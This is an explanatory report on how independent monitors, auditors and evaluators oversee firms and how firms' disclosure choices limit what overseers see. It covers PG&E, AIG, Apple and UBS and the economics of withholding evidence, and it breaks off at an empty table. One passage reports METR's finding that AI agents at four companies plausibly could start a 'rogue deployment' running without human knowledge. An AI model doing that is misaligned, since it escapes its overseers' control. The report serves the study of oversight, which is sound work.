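# Independent monitors of regulated firms: how disclosure choices limit what the overseer can see

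## What is an independent monitor, and where does its evidence come from?

An independent monitor is an outside person or team that checks whether a company is meeting its obligations under a settlement or court order, usually after the company has broken the law. In 2019, the former federal judge Mark Filip was the monitor for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility whose equipment had started several destructive wildfires. His teams inspected about 71 miles of the company's power lines. According to KQED's *PG&E 'Falling Short' in Removing Hazardous Trees Near Power Lines*, they found nearly 3,300 trees that PG&E's clearing program had missed, and one tree within inches of a live wire, five months after a contractor had reported that the tree had been dealt with.

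Filip could compare the company's records with the trees. Many overseers, meaning any outsiders charged with checking a firm, have only the records the firm keeps.

### Four kinds of overseer

A monitor works in a firm for a limited time under a settlement or a court order. Khanna and Dickinson (2007), in *The Corporate Monitor*, defined the term more narrowly, covering only settlements with the government. These settlements include deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file charges but do not pursue them as long as the firm meets the terms, and non-prosecution agreements, in which they file no charges. A judge, however, created Filip's post as part of PG&E's probation for breaking pipeline safety laws. A person's title does not reliably show whether they are a monitor. Root (2014), in *The Monitor-“Client” Relationship*, listed "independent consultant" among the names in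 use, and the Department of Justice has counted anyone who checks compliance with a civil settlement as a monitor, even if their title is trustee or auditor.

A third-party auditor checks a firm's claims or practices against a stated standard, as accountants do when they examine a listed company's yearly accounts. Root distinguishes monitors from "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper uses its reputation to vouch for a firm before anything has gone wrong, while a monitor comes in after a known failure to find its causes and recommend changes.

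Government inspectors are public employees who check firms under powers that a statute gives their agency. PG&E had government inspectors too. In November 2020, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2020) wrote to the company that commission staff were looking into an apparent pattern of failings in its tree and equipment maintenance. A regulator can also add its own monitor, and CPUC later approved an Independent Safety Monitor for PG&E, drawing in part on the federal monitor's final report of November 2021.

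The newest kind of independent monitor is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to some of its internal systems. The research group METR came close to this role when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays | Who receives the report | If the firm refuses a document |
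|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | A judge, or prosecutors choosing among the firm's nominees | The firm | The court, or prosecutors and the firm | The monitor can tell the court or prosecutors, who decide what follows |
| Third-party auditor | Usually the firm | Usually the firm | The firm, and often its investors | The auditor seeks other evidence, and may qualify or withhold its opinion |
| Government inspector | A public agency | Taxpayers, or the industry through fees | The agency | Depends on the agency's statute |
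| Embedded evaluator | The company and the evaluator, by agreement | No general rule | The company, and the public in part | The evaluator can disclose the gap or walk away |

The last column matters most for what follows, and there is little official guidance on it for monitors. *Selection and Use of Monitors in Deferred Prosecution Agreements and Non-Prosecution Agreements* (Morford, 2008) set out nine principles for the Justice Department, none of which deals with a firm that refuses to hand over a document. The closest principle concerns a firm that does not adopt a monitor's recommendation within a reasonable time. The monitor or the firm should report this to the government, along with the firm's reasons, and the government may count it against the firm. Prosecutors can also extend the monitorship of a firm that has not met its obligations. The monitor's own power is therefore mostly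 the power to report to the government, and the details depend on the individual agreement.

Auditors have a more exact rule for missing evidence. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US listed companies. Under its *AS 2315*, an auditor who cannot examine a chosen item, perhaps because the paperwork is missing, first asks whether the conclusion would still hold if that item were wrong. If so, the auditor can leave the item alone, and if not, the auditor should consider other ways to get enough evidence. Either way, the auditor must ask what the missing evidence implies about the risk of fraud and the integrity of management, but can do this only if they know that the evidence ought to exist.

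### From an event to a published report

Evidence reaches the public in six stages, and some of it can be lost at each one: an event, a record of it, the firm's search for that record, the firm's selection of what to hand over, the overseer's sample, and the published report.

At PG&E, the hazard was a tree growing too close to a wire. If a contractor walked past without noticing the tree, the contractor made no record of it, and no later request for documents could have produced one. Most of these gaps are accidental, but a firm can also create them deliberately by skipping an inspection or test whose result it would rather not have.

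Next, somebody has to record the event truthfully. In November 2018, PG&E listed the tree beside the live wire for work, and in February 2019 a contractor reported the job complete. On July 12, Filip's team found the tree with its leaves burned from touching the line in the wind. Filip (2019) told the court that the inspections were not designed to test record-keeping but had revealed substantial problems with it. PG&E acknowledged the problems.

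When an overseer asks for records, the firm's staff search for them. They may use the wrong search term, overlook a contractor's separate system, or search after a routine deletion has removed the records. The overseer usually sees the results but not how staff searched, so a careless search that finds nothing looks the same as a thorough one that finds nothing.

The firm selects what to hand over from what the search turns up. It may hold back material as outside the agreed scope (the questions, dates, units and systems open to the overseer), as a trade secret, or as privileged communication with its lawyers, and some of this is lawful. A firm can also be selective in what it counts, so a total can mislead even when nothing in it is invented. In a later report, covered by Claims Journal (2020), Filip found that PG&E had pushed to meet its 2019 inspection targets partly by counting stretches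 of line with fewer trees, or none at all, contrary to its own model of where the risk lay.

The overseer then examines part of what is available. Filip's 71 miles compare with about 25,000 miles of PG&E line in areas of high fire threat, or roughly 0.3 percent of that length. A small sample can still support a sound estimate if everything in the population had a chance of selection. PCAOB gives a worked example in which an auditor takes every twentieth item from a list of 1,000, 50 items in all, and finds overstatements of $3,000. Since the sample is one twentieth of the list, the estimate for the whole is

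$3,000 ÷ (50/1,000) = $60,000.

The calculation covers only the 1,000 items on the list. If the firm left off another 200, those items could not have been selected, and the $60,000 does not account for them. Auditors call such a list the "population", and whoever compiles it determines which items can be sampled.

In the last stage, the overseer condenses its findings into a report, and someone may redact information from it before others read it. Filip dated his letter July 26, 2019, and the public could read it from August 14. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, METR also wrote a private report for each of the four AI companies. Each company could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the public version. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except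 where the report noted otherwise. Readers of redacted reports rarely get such an assurance, though they have to take METR's word for this one.

### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a teenager brings home three marked school tests, all with good grades. A parent calls the teacher, who confirms that all three grades are right. The parent now knows that the evidence is correct, but not whether it is complete, because checking these three tests can't reveal whether the teenager left out a fourth. To find that out, the parent has to ask the teacher how many tests the class took.

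Auditing rules have long included this point. PCAOB warns that auditors who confirm the debts recorded as owed to a company cannot rely on this to reveal debts it never recorded. Enlarging the sample does not solve the problem, even if it covers every entry. The auditor needs to sample from a source where the missing items would appear. For example, an auditor can look for unrecorded bills by tracing back payments the company made after the accounts closed, and for unrecorded sales by starting from shipping documents. A separate PCAOB standard, *AS 1105*, requires auditors who rely on information from the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls meant to ensure them.

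Filip's teams did the equivalent when they went to the power lines. An audit of PG&E's completed work orders might have caught the false certification if the auditor had visited that tree, but it could not have found the trees for which no work order existed. The teams' method needs a source that the firm did not compile. Trees are an unusually easy case because they stay where they are, whereas a conversation, a discarded draft or an abandoned laboratory test may leave no trace outside the firm's own files.

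An AI developer's evaluation data include everything that a test of an AI model produces or depends on: settings, attempts, scores, grading rules, and transcripts, which are the stored records of what a model was told, wrote and did in one run. An outsider with access to the model can run a new test, but generally needs the company's logs to learn how many runs took place last month and what happened in them. Outside review has still grown quickly. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described access to non-public facts about how four companies used AI internally, and concluded that their AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. By late 2026, METR had also listed an assessment of the pace of AI research at Anthropic and an investigation of agents' behavior in a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Such findings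 depend partly on material that the companies chose or agreed to supply.

### How US policy on monitors has changed

Khanna and Dickinson traced the corporate monitor to special masters, outsiders who helped the English Chancery court in the early sixteenth century, and more recently to civil cases under the US racketeering statute, RICO. The Justice Department filed at least twenty such cases between 1982 and 2004 and won a court-appointed overseer in nearly all of them. Those overseers came in after a judgment. The modern form, a monitor whom a firm accepts in a settlement to avoid trial, dates from the Prudential Securities case of 1994. Its use spread after 2003, when a Department memo gave a company's cooperation more weight in decisions about whether to charge it.

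The appointments were controversial because the work was lucrative and prosecutors helped choose who got it. The law firm WilmerHale's *Department of Justice Issues Guidance Regarding the Selection and Use of Monitors* (2008) recounted that the Department issued Morford's principles in March 2008, on the eve of a congressional hearing where John Ashcroft, a former attorney general, was due to testify about his own appointment as a monitor. Morford described the monitor as an agent of neither the firm nor the government, free to speak to both. Root doubted this neutrality, noting that companies and the public still saw monitors as working for the government. Morford also said that a monitor's duties should be no broader than necessary to reduce the risk of the same misconduct recurring. They do not include investigating past misconduct, although knowledge of it may inform the monitor's work.

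Company officials also complained to Congress's audit office that they had little leverage over the amount or scope of monitors' work (GAO 2009). The Justice Department has since gone back and forth on the use of monitors. When it first published the names of its Fraud Section's monitors in April 2020, thirteen monitorships were active, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Now Publishing Names of Active Compliance Monitors* (2020). Mondaq's *Compliance Monitors Are Once Again In Vogue* reported that in October 2021 Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, withdrew any earlier guidance that treated monitors as disfavored or exceptional.

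The current policy began on May 12, 2025. Galeotti (2025), in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters*, kept Morford's principles, replaced the Criminal Division's memos of 2009, 2018 and 2023, and told prosecutors to weigh four things before imposing a monitor:

- the risk of a repeat offense that would significantly affect US interests;
- whether another regulator already provides enough oversight;
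- the state of the firm's compliance program and culture when it settles;
- whether the firm's controls are mature enough for it to test them itself.

When prosecutors still want a monitor, the firm nominates three to five candidates and marks its favorite, and prosecutors can reject any or all of them. The agreement caps hourly rates, and the Division approves a cost estimate before each phase of the review. The firm, the monitor and the government meet at least twice a year. In a companion memo, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, Galeotti (2025) called monitors a "heavy-handed intervention" for firms that could not otherwise be expected to reform, and announced a review of every existing monitorship.

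The concern about cost is fair, since the firm pays and had little say over the bill. But the budget rule affects what a monitor can find. Filip changed his inspections midway when record-keeping problems turned up that he had not been looking for. Under the 2025 rules, a monitor who needs more money to follow such a lead must first show the Division that the extra work is necessary and get its written approval.

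In March 2026 the Department extended the approach to nearly all its corporate criminal cases. It will not require monitors for companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate (Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, 2026). A firm that cooperates but narrowly misses the definition of self-reporting may still get a non-prosecution agreement without a monitor, and only antitrust cases keep a separate regime (Mondaq, *2026 Mid-Year Update On DOJ Corporate And White Collar Enforcement*, 2026). By July, Chemerinsky and McCarthy (2026) wrote in *How DOJ Is Approaching Monitorship After Signaling Limits* that the policy appeared to cement the previous year's shift. An October directive gave the Department's own Corporate Enforcement Section the lead in checking whether firms comply with their settlements (National Law Review, *DOJ Issues Corporate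 Enforcement Directive*).

Prosecutors can still use monitors in late 2026, but do so only as an exception. More of the checking now falls to government staff outside the firm and to the firm itself. Galeotti pointed to one substitute, the requirement that company leaders certify at the end of an agreement, under penalty of law, that their compliance program is effective. This certificate is a management assertion, a statement by the firm about itself, and the government is taking it on trust unless somebody tests it. The threat of prosecution gives executives a strong reason not to sign a false certificate. It does less to prevent false certificates when executives don't know the relevant facts, and the government would still need some way to learn that a certificate was wrong.

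## Why does a firm's silence not give it away?

A regulator who cannot test a firm's certificate might still learn something from what the firm does not show. If a utility publishes inspection results for nine of its ten districts, most people would guess that the tenth did badly. Around 1980, economists showed formally that, under strict conditions, a firm cannot gain by hiding anything. Overseers often work where at least one of those conditions fails.

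### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, described a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can see from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the number. The seller can leave the box unlabeled or put any true label on it, such as "at least three apples", but cannot lie.

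Suppose buyers start by treating an unlabeled box as average, and pay for 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 lose money by staying silent, so they label their boxes. The remaining unlabeled boxes hold 25 apples on average. Once buyers realize this, they pay for only 25, and sellers with 26 to 50 apples start using labels too. The average drops to about 12, then to 6, and keeps dropping until only sellers of empty boxes have nothing to gain from a label. Economists call this "unraveling". Buyers who understand it can assume from the start that a missing label means zero apples and that "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have claimed seven.

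Grossman chose to model a hard case, a monopolist who will never deal with the same buyers again and so has the strongest motive to mislead them. Even this seller discloses everything. If real firms behaved this way, laws requiring them to disclose particular facts would add little to a law against lying.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version and noted that the two sides could be a regulated firm and its regulator. The firm holds several pieces of data, and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Because the firm can always disclose everything, it never chooses a report that leaves the regulator with a lower opinion of it than full disclosure would. The regulator therefore never underestimates a firm. But a regulator who reasons correctly is right on average, and so could overestimate some firms only by underestimating others. The regulator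 therefore doesn't overestimate any firm either, and no firm gains by withholding data.

The result depends on six assumptions:

- The firm cannot lie, because others can check whatever it shows.
- Showing and checking the evidence cost nothing.
- The reader knows what evidence the firm has, and notices if some is missing.
- The reader can take in everything the firm shows.
- The reader can respond to small differences in quality, for instance by paying slightly more.
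- The reader is fully skeptical about silence, and the firm expects this.

Milgrom acknowledged that the third assumption demands a lot. The buyer must be able to verify each fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know." Most overseers can't check whether a report is complete. Milgrom suggested studying a seller whose number of records the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue it.

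### When the reader doesn't know whether evidence exists

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) asks why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. One answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has this information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarizes Dye's point as silence looking the same as ignorance.

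A small example shows how much a firm can hide this way. Suppose that firms' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and that each firm has evidence of its own quality with probability p. A firm without evidence has to stay silent. A firm with evidence shows it if its quality is above some threshold t, and otherwise keeps quiet. The silent firms are then a mixture of two groups:

- firms with no evidence, which make up 1 − p of all firms and have an average quality of 1/2;
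- firms hiding evidence, which make up p × t of all firms and have an average quality of t/2.

A regulator who sees only silence should estimate the average quality of the mixture. A firm whose quality is exactly t must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t].

The solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), which gives the following results.

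| Chance that a firm has evidence (p) | Quality below which it stays silent (t) | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms that are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | None |

Even when nine firms in ten have evidence, the worst 24 percent of those firms withhold it. The regulator can work out that about two thirds of the silent firms are hiding something, but not which ones, so it treats them all as having a quality of 0.24. This overrates a firm whose true quality is 0.05 and, on average, underrates the firms that have no evidence, whose quality averages 0.5. Those firms can't correct the mistake, because a firm usually can't prove that it has nothing to show. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives this as a common reason why unraveling fails. If the regulator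 penalized silence more heavily, more firms would disclose, but the penalty would also fall on firms with nothing to disclose.

Firms can also influence p. If a firm often skips inspections, or keeps such poor records that a missing one would surprise nobody, its silence becomes less suspicious.

The table also shows that knowing a record exists helps an overseer much more than being fairly sure of it. The threshold falls by 0.17 when p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and by 0.24 when p rises from 0.9 to 1, so the last ten percentage points of certainty expose more than the previous forty.

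If an overseer learns that a contractor inspected a certain power line on March 3, the firm can no longer pass off its silence about that line as ignorance. It has to hand over the inspection report or refuse, and the overseer can treat an unexplained refusal as bad news. The overseer gains this advantage just from knowing that the inspection took place, so a register that lists tests before their results are known can be useful even if it contains no results. The overseer still needs to check that any report it receives is true, and needs some power to act on a refusal.

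### When disclosure is costly, or the decision is pass or fail

A firm may also stay silent when everyone knows it has evidence, if showing the evidence is expensive, for example because a competitor might profit from it. Verrecchia analyzed this case in 1983. As Richarson summarized the result in *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), a fixed cost of disclosure creates a threshold below which firms withhold, and the threshold rises with the cost.

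The same scale from 0 to 1 can illustrate this. Suppose that every firm has evidence, and that showing it costs c. A firm at the threshold t gets t − c if it discloses. If it stays silent, the regulator treats it as an average silent firm, with a quality of t/2. The two are equal when

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If disclosure costs 0.1, firms with quality below 0.2 stay silent. If it costs 0.3, firms below 0.6 do. Silence is still a sign of lower quality, but the monitor can no longer use it to tell mediocre firms from terrible ones.

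The regulator's estimate for a silent firm is t/2, which equals c, the cost of disclosure. A regulator who believes this cost is 0.1 will rate silent firms at 0.1, and one who believes it is 0.3 will rate them at 0.3. A firm therefore benefits from convincing the regulator that disclosure would do it great harm. Sometimes it would, and the regulator should take that into account, but the firm usually knows the real cost better than the regulator does.

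A cost does not protect every silent firm. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that costs prevent full disclosure only if they outweigh the benefits of disclosing. In the example above, a tiny cost would silence only the firms at the very bottom, which had little to gain from disclosing. Costs can also fall over time, as secrets lose their value to competitors. In slides on Verrecchia's paper, Zhu notes that the threshold would then fall too, which could help explain why firms report some news late.

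A firm's silence may hide an old result rather than a bad one. *Information Divergence* considers firms whose observations are accurate but of different ages. When certifying an observation costs money, these firms certify the fresh ones and stay silent about those past a certain age. For example, a utility that doesn't disclose the date of its last inspection may have inspected a long time ago, which an overseer would also want to know.

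A regulator's limited choices can also protect weak firms. A buyer can pay slightly more for one extra apple, but a prosecutor either ends a monitorship or extends it. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) studies readers with a limited number of possible responses and notes that firms may then get away with withholding information.

Suppose that a regulator approves any firm with an expected quality of at least 0.6, and that every firm above 0.2 truthfully reports only that its quality is at least 0.2. The average quality of these firms is 0.6, so the regulator approves them all. A firm at 0.9 has no reason to be more specific, since it passes anyway. But because it stays vague, the regulator can't distinguish it from the firms between 0.2 and 0.6, which would all fail if every firm disclosed its exact quality.

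### What missing records do to a random sample

An overseer doesn't have to wait for the firm to volunteer evidence, and can draw a random sample from the firm's records. Suppose that a firm has 10,000 inspection records, and 300 of them (3 percent) show a serious fault. Each randomly chosen record has a 0.97 chance of being fine, so the chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one bad record is

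1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Now suppose that half of the bad records disappear before the overseer gets the list. There are 150 bad records left among 9,850, or about 1.5 percent, and the chance of finding one drops to

1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The overseer could restore the 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad record by examining about 200 records instead of 100, but would need a reason to do so. If all 300 bad records are in a separate system that the overseer doesn't know about, the chance is zero, even if the overseer reads all of the other 9,700.

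If an auditor checks 100 random records from a firm's list and finds no faults, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the records on the list are bad. But a firm that has kept all its bad records off the list will produce a clean sample every time.

Knowing the total helps, as it did with the teenager's school tests. An overseer who knows that the firm made 10,000 inspection records but receives a list of 9,700 can ask about the other 300. If the firm can't account for them, the overseer can again draw conclusions from its silence.

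### Are real readers skeptical enough?

So far we have assumed that the reader reasons perfectly, an assumption economists have tested in laboratory games. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants (senders) decided whether to reveal private information to others (receivers). Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Overseers rarely get such feedback, because records that a firm has successfully hidden seldom come to light.

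People who see one fact disclosed may also fail to become more suspicious about another that is withheld. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which some senders could disclose one attribute and others could disclose two. Those with two revealed more bad news because they expected receivers who saw only one to be suspicious about the other, but the receivers did not become more suspicious. A firm that worked this out could show one set of results and withhold another with little harm to its reputation.

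The most detailed recent test is *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026), which studied 414 students at Columbia and New York University. It separated two things a firm can do with unfavorable evidence: conceal it, or show something better instead.

In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Both urns held balls marked A, B, C or D, but 45 percent of the balls in the red urn were marked A, compared with 10 percent in the yellow urn. The sender saw the urn's color and the balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball in some versions of the game and up to three in others. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the urn's color. Everyone knew how many balls the sender had drawn.

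When senders drew only one ball, they could show it or conceal it. They showed it 66 percent of the time. The theory predicts at least 78 percent, because only a sender with a D, the worst ball, loses nothing by hiding it. Earlier experiments had found the same failure of unraveling, and Farina and colleagues cite similar findings from real markets, including nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades.

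When senders drew 10 or 50 balls, they showed 95 to 100 percent of the number they were allowed to show, and mostly picked the best ones. Milgrom had predicted that sellers would behave this way when a buyer can take in only a few of their facts. A firm can likewise answer every request from an overseer and still mislead it by choosing the most favorable facts.

Receivers understood part of the problem. When they saw an A that was the only ball drawn, their average guess was 0.82, which is correct if senders always show an A, since 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 0.82. When the sender had chosen the A from 50 balls, the average guess fell to 0.64, but it should have fallen further. Even the yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws more than 99 percent of the time, so if every sender picked the best ball, receivers could learn almost nothing about the urn from an A, and the right guess would be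 about 0.50.

Some senders did not pick the best ball, which made an A somewhat more informative than it would have been if they all had. Farina and colleagues therefore calculated the best response to what senders actually did. In the one-ball games, when the number of draws rose from 1 to 50, receivers should have lowered their guesses for the same grade by about 26 points out of 100. They lowered them by 17. Receivers made errors of similar size with concealed and selected evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

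In the version with 50 draws and three balls to show, about 17 percent of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow, apparently because they did not want to deceive anyone. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who always showed their best. Some people inside firms presumably feel the same reluctance, which makes the evidence they hand over more useful but would leave them worse off.

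The participants were students playing for about $30, not professional auditors, whose job is to be skeptical. But the students had advantages that auditors often lack. They knew exactly how many balls the sender had drawn, and after every round they saw all of those balls and the color of the urn. Receivers were still too optimistic in the last 15 of 30 rounds, the only ones analyzed, when they had had time to learn. An overseer who doesn't know how many records exist and never finds out what was missing could well do worse.

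These results also suggest that a rule requiring the firm to hand over a fixed number of records has limits. The rule stops firms from concealing, but Farina and colleagues point out that it does little when the firm has many records to choose from, since concealment has then almost disappeared anyway. A firm that must supply three inspection reports out of fifty can comply fully by supplying its three best, just as an AI developer can publish the best of several test scores. The overseer learns more by choosing the three reports from a list they know is complete.

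## What may a company lawfully keep from its monitor?

An unexplained refusal to hand over a record is a bad sign, but companies can usually give a reason. They may cite legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with their lawyers about legal advice, or bank secrecy, data protection or trade secrets. A company with nothing to hide might give the same reason as one hiding a great deal, so the overseer learns little from it.

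### What the agreements say

How much a company can refuse to disclose depends first on the agreement it signed. When the French bank Société Générale settled a US sanctions case in 2018, it promised prosecutors access to "any and all non-privileged books, records, accounts, correspondence, files". This clause covers only non-privileged material, so the bank can withhold its lawyers' advice. Daniel Levy and Doreen Klein, lawyers at McKool Smith, quote the clause in their chapter of *The Guide to Monitorships*, edited by Barkow, Barofsky and Perrelli (2019).

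One of the guide's editors, Neil Barofsky, later negotiated a much broader clause for himself. He is the ombudsman overseeing an inquiry by the Swiss bank UBS into Nazi-linked accounts at Credit Suisse, which UBS bought in 2023. UBS hired him voluntarily, so he is not a monitor in the strict sense. In *Testimony of Neil M. Barofsky* (2026), he says his contract allows "no restrictions other than those required by law" on his access to documents. If the bank refuses a request, it "must state, in writing, the particular reasons therefor", he told the US Senate in *Questions for the Record* (2026).

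The words "required by law" matter because secrecy laws can forbid a company to share a record, whereas the company may waive privilege. Under the Justice Department's usual terms for monitors in bribery cases, a company that wants to withhold material on either ground must work with the monitor to resolve the matter to the monitor's satisfaction. The monitor might accept a redacted copy, or interview employees about the underlying facts, which privilege does not protect.

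Bank secrecy has restricted what Barofsky can publish more than what he can read. UBS's outside lawyers advised that naming some account holders in public could be a crime under Swiss law. In his Senate testimony, he therefore used client information from the archives only if it was already public or the client had no surviving legal successor. He plans to give UBS a full report in Switzerland, and UBS will then decide how much of it Swiss law allows the bank to release.

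A foreign regulator may also refuse, on secrecy grounds, to let a US monitor examine a bank's local branch. Data protection law creates similar difficulties when records contain personal details, so companies often remove names or have the monitor read the files in the country where they are stored. Trade secrecy is a weaker reason for refusing a monitor who has promised confidentiality, and companies use it mainly to keep the monitor's report from competitors.

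### Why a monitor is not the company's lawyer

Many monitors are lawyers, but settlements almost always state that the monitor is not acting as the company's lawyer. A lawyer has to argue the client's case and keep its secrets, while a monitor has to be free to report the company to the government.

Legal privilege creates a problem for a company that wants to be open with its monitor. Suppose its lawyers write a memo concluding that a sales team probably paid bribes. The company can normally keep that memo from anyone who sues it. But if it shows the memo to a monitor, shareholders suing over the bribes can argue that the company has waived its privilege, and can demand a copy. Most federal appeals courts have rejected the idea that a company can waive privilege for the government and keep it against everyone else.

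Whether privilege protects outside compliance advice can also depend on when the company gets it. Levy and Klein note that when a company under investigation hires compliance experts through its lawyers, hoping to avoid a monitor, privilege may protect their work. It generally does not protect the work of a monitor imposed by a settlement. A company therefore has a reason to get its frankest assessment before it settles, because it may be able to keep that assessment from a later monitor. Settlements with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can limit this use of privilege. In a 2018 order against the investment firm Yucaipa, the SEC barred the firm from using privilege to stop its consultant from passing documents to SEC staff.

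Lawyers have tried several ways to solve the waiver problem. The simplest is a clause, like the one in Barofsky's contract, stating that giving the monitor access does not waive privilege. But the clause binds only those who sign it, so a court might not honor it in a lawsuit brought by someone else.

A court order gives stronger protection. In 2005, the software company Computer Associates, its court-appointed examiner and the government jointly obtained an order protecting everything the examiner received or produced. Since 2008, Federal Rule of Evidence 502(d) has also allowed federal courts to order that disclosing a privileged document does not waive the privilege, even against people who are not parties to the case. Levy and Klein call this route untested for monitors. It would also be hard to use with a non-prosecution agreement, which prosecutors do not file in court.

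Root proposed a statutory privilege for communications among the monitor, the company and the government. Root argued that monitors advise a company as well as police it, and could advise it better under binding rules about who may learn what. Root acknowledged that the privilege might compromise monitors' independence, help companies shield misconduct, and deprive private plaintiffs and the public of information.

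How much plaintiffs lose depends on which documents the law protects. If a company can show its monitor an existing privileged memo without waiving privilege, plaintiffs lose nothing, because they had no right to the memo before. Root's proposal would also protect new communications, including some that plaintiffs might otherwise obtain.

Courts have similarly protected records that exist only because of a settlement. In 1998, a federal appeals court kept private plaintiffs from obtaining tapes of stock traders' calls because the firms had made them only to comply with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. Two years later, a court protected training materials that the restaurant chain Denny's had created under its own decree, but ordered the company to produce similar materials from before the decree.

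### AIG: the monitor whose remit missed the danger

A company doesn't need grounds to refuse a request that its monitor never has reason to make. In November 2004, the insurer AIG settled charges that it had helped other companies, including the bank PNC, make their finances look better than they were. Under the settlement, the lawyer James Cole served as an independent consultant and reviewed deals from 2000 onward to see whether AIG's clients had used them to break accounting rules. A second settlement, in 2006, extended his work to AIG's own financial reporting and compliance.

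Cole was still AIG's monitor in September 2008, when the company nearly collapsed and the government rescued it. Much of the damage came from credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG had in effect insured mortgage-related debt. AIG Financial Products, the unit that sold them, had also designed the PNC deals.

The problem was the scope of Cole's assignment rather than any known refusal by AIG to share information. He was supposed to look for deals that misrepresented clients' accounts, not to judge whether AIG could afford its own bets. Even with every record relevant to that assignment, he would not have been responsible for finding the risk that brought the company down. A broader assignment might have made him responsible, though AIG's regulators had wider powers and also failed to prevent the collapse.

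### Apple: a dispute over interviews and documents

In July 2013, federal judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. In October, she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to review Apple's antitrust policies and training. Within weeks, he asked for documents and for interviews with top executives and directors.

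Apple resisted Bromwich's early interviews and objected to the breadth of his requests. It said he had nothing to assess yet, because Cote had ordered him to assess its policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment. It also accused him of running an unlimited investigation and argued that his hourly fees gave him a financial interest in expanding it.

Cote rejected these arguments in January 2014. The next month, the federal appeals court in New York let Bromwich continue but adopted a narrow reading of his job, which the government had accepted. He could demand documents and interviews only on subjects relevant to whether Apple had suitable antitrust policies and was teaching them to its staff, and he could not investigate whether employees were obeying antitrust law. The same court refused to disqualify him in 2015. The monitorship ended that October after the Justice Department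 told Cote that Apple had improved its program, despite a difficult relationship with the monitor.

Apple failed to remove its monitor but obtained a firm limit on what he could ask for. The limit was reasonable given the wording of Cote's order, but it meant that Bromwich could properly approve Apple's training without knowing whether anyone followed it.

### Credit Suisse and UBS: what counts as a document?

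The inquiry that Barofsky oversees began after the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organization, told Credit Suisse in 2020 that it had new information about the bank's Nazi ties. The bank hired the consulting firm AlixPartners to investigate and, in 2021, hired Barofsky to check the firm's work. In 2022, the bank stopped giving him some documents and told him to drop several topics. When he refused, the bank fired him. It then declined to publish his report, which became public only after a Senate committee subpoenaed it.

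UBS rehired him in 2023 under the stronger contract. By his account, he had full access to the archives for about two years, and his team opened boxes of records with AlixPartners. In November 2025, soon after he told UBS that the Senate might hold a hearing, the bank began having outside lawyers screen documents before his team could see them.

The main dispute is over files from the 1990s, when Holocaust victims and their heirs sued Swiss banks. In *Testimony of Robert Karofsky, President of UBS Americas*, Karofsky (2026) said UBS was withholding communications with its lawyers from that period because the Wiesenthal Center and others had threatened new lawsuits. He also argued that the files fell outside an inquiry about the war. UBS had already shared privileged material from before the 1990s, which it would not have had to do in an ordinary lawsuit.

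Barofsky has a good reason to want the later files. In 2001, Credit Suisse told a Swiss historical commission that it had no sign of a business relationship with a holding company run by the SS, the Nazi organization in charge of the concentration camps. His inquiry found that the bank's own investigative files from the 1990s contained a card recording an account controlled by one of that company's managers, the SS officer Leo Volk.

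Both sides cite the contract. UBS relies on a clause saying that access to privileged information, "to the extent" the bank grants it, will not waive privilege. The bank takes this to mean it may decide whether to grant access. Barofsky replies that the clause appears in the section on confidentiality and governs only what he does with documents he already has. His reading fits the wording better, since the access clause makes an exception only for restrictions required by law, and no law requires UBS to assert privilege.

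The two sides have also disagreed about how much is missing. The figures below come from Barofsky's answers to the Senate and two Bloomberg articles, *UBS Withholding 22,000 Pages in Nazi Accounts Probe, Investigator Says* and *UBS Hits Back Over Nazi-Accounts Probe Amid Senate Pressure*.

| Date in 2026 | Amount withheld or redacted |
|---|---|
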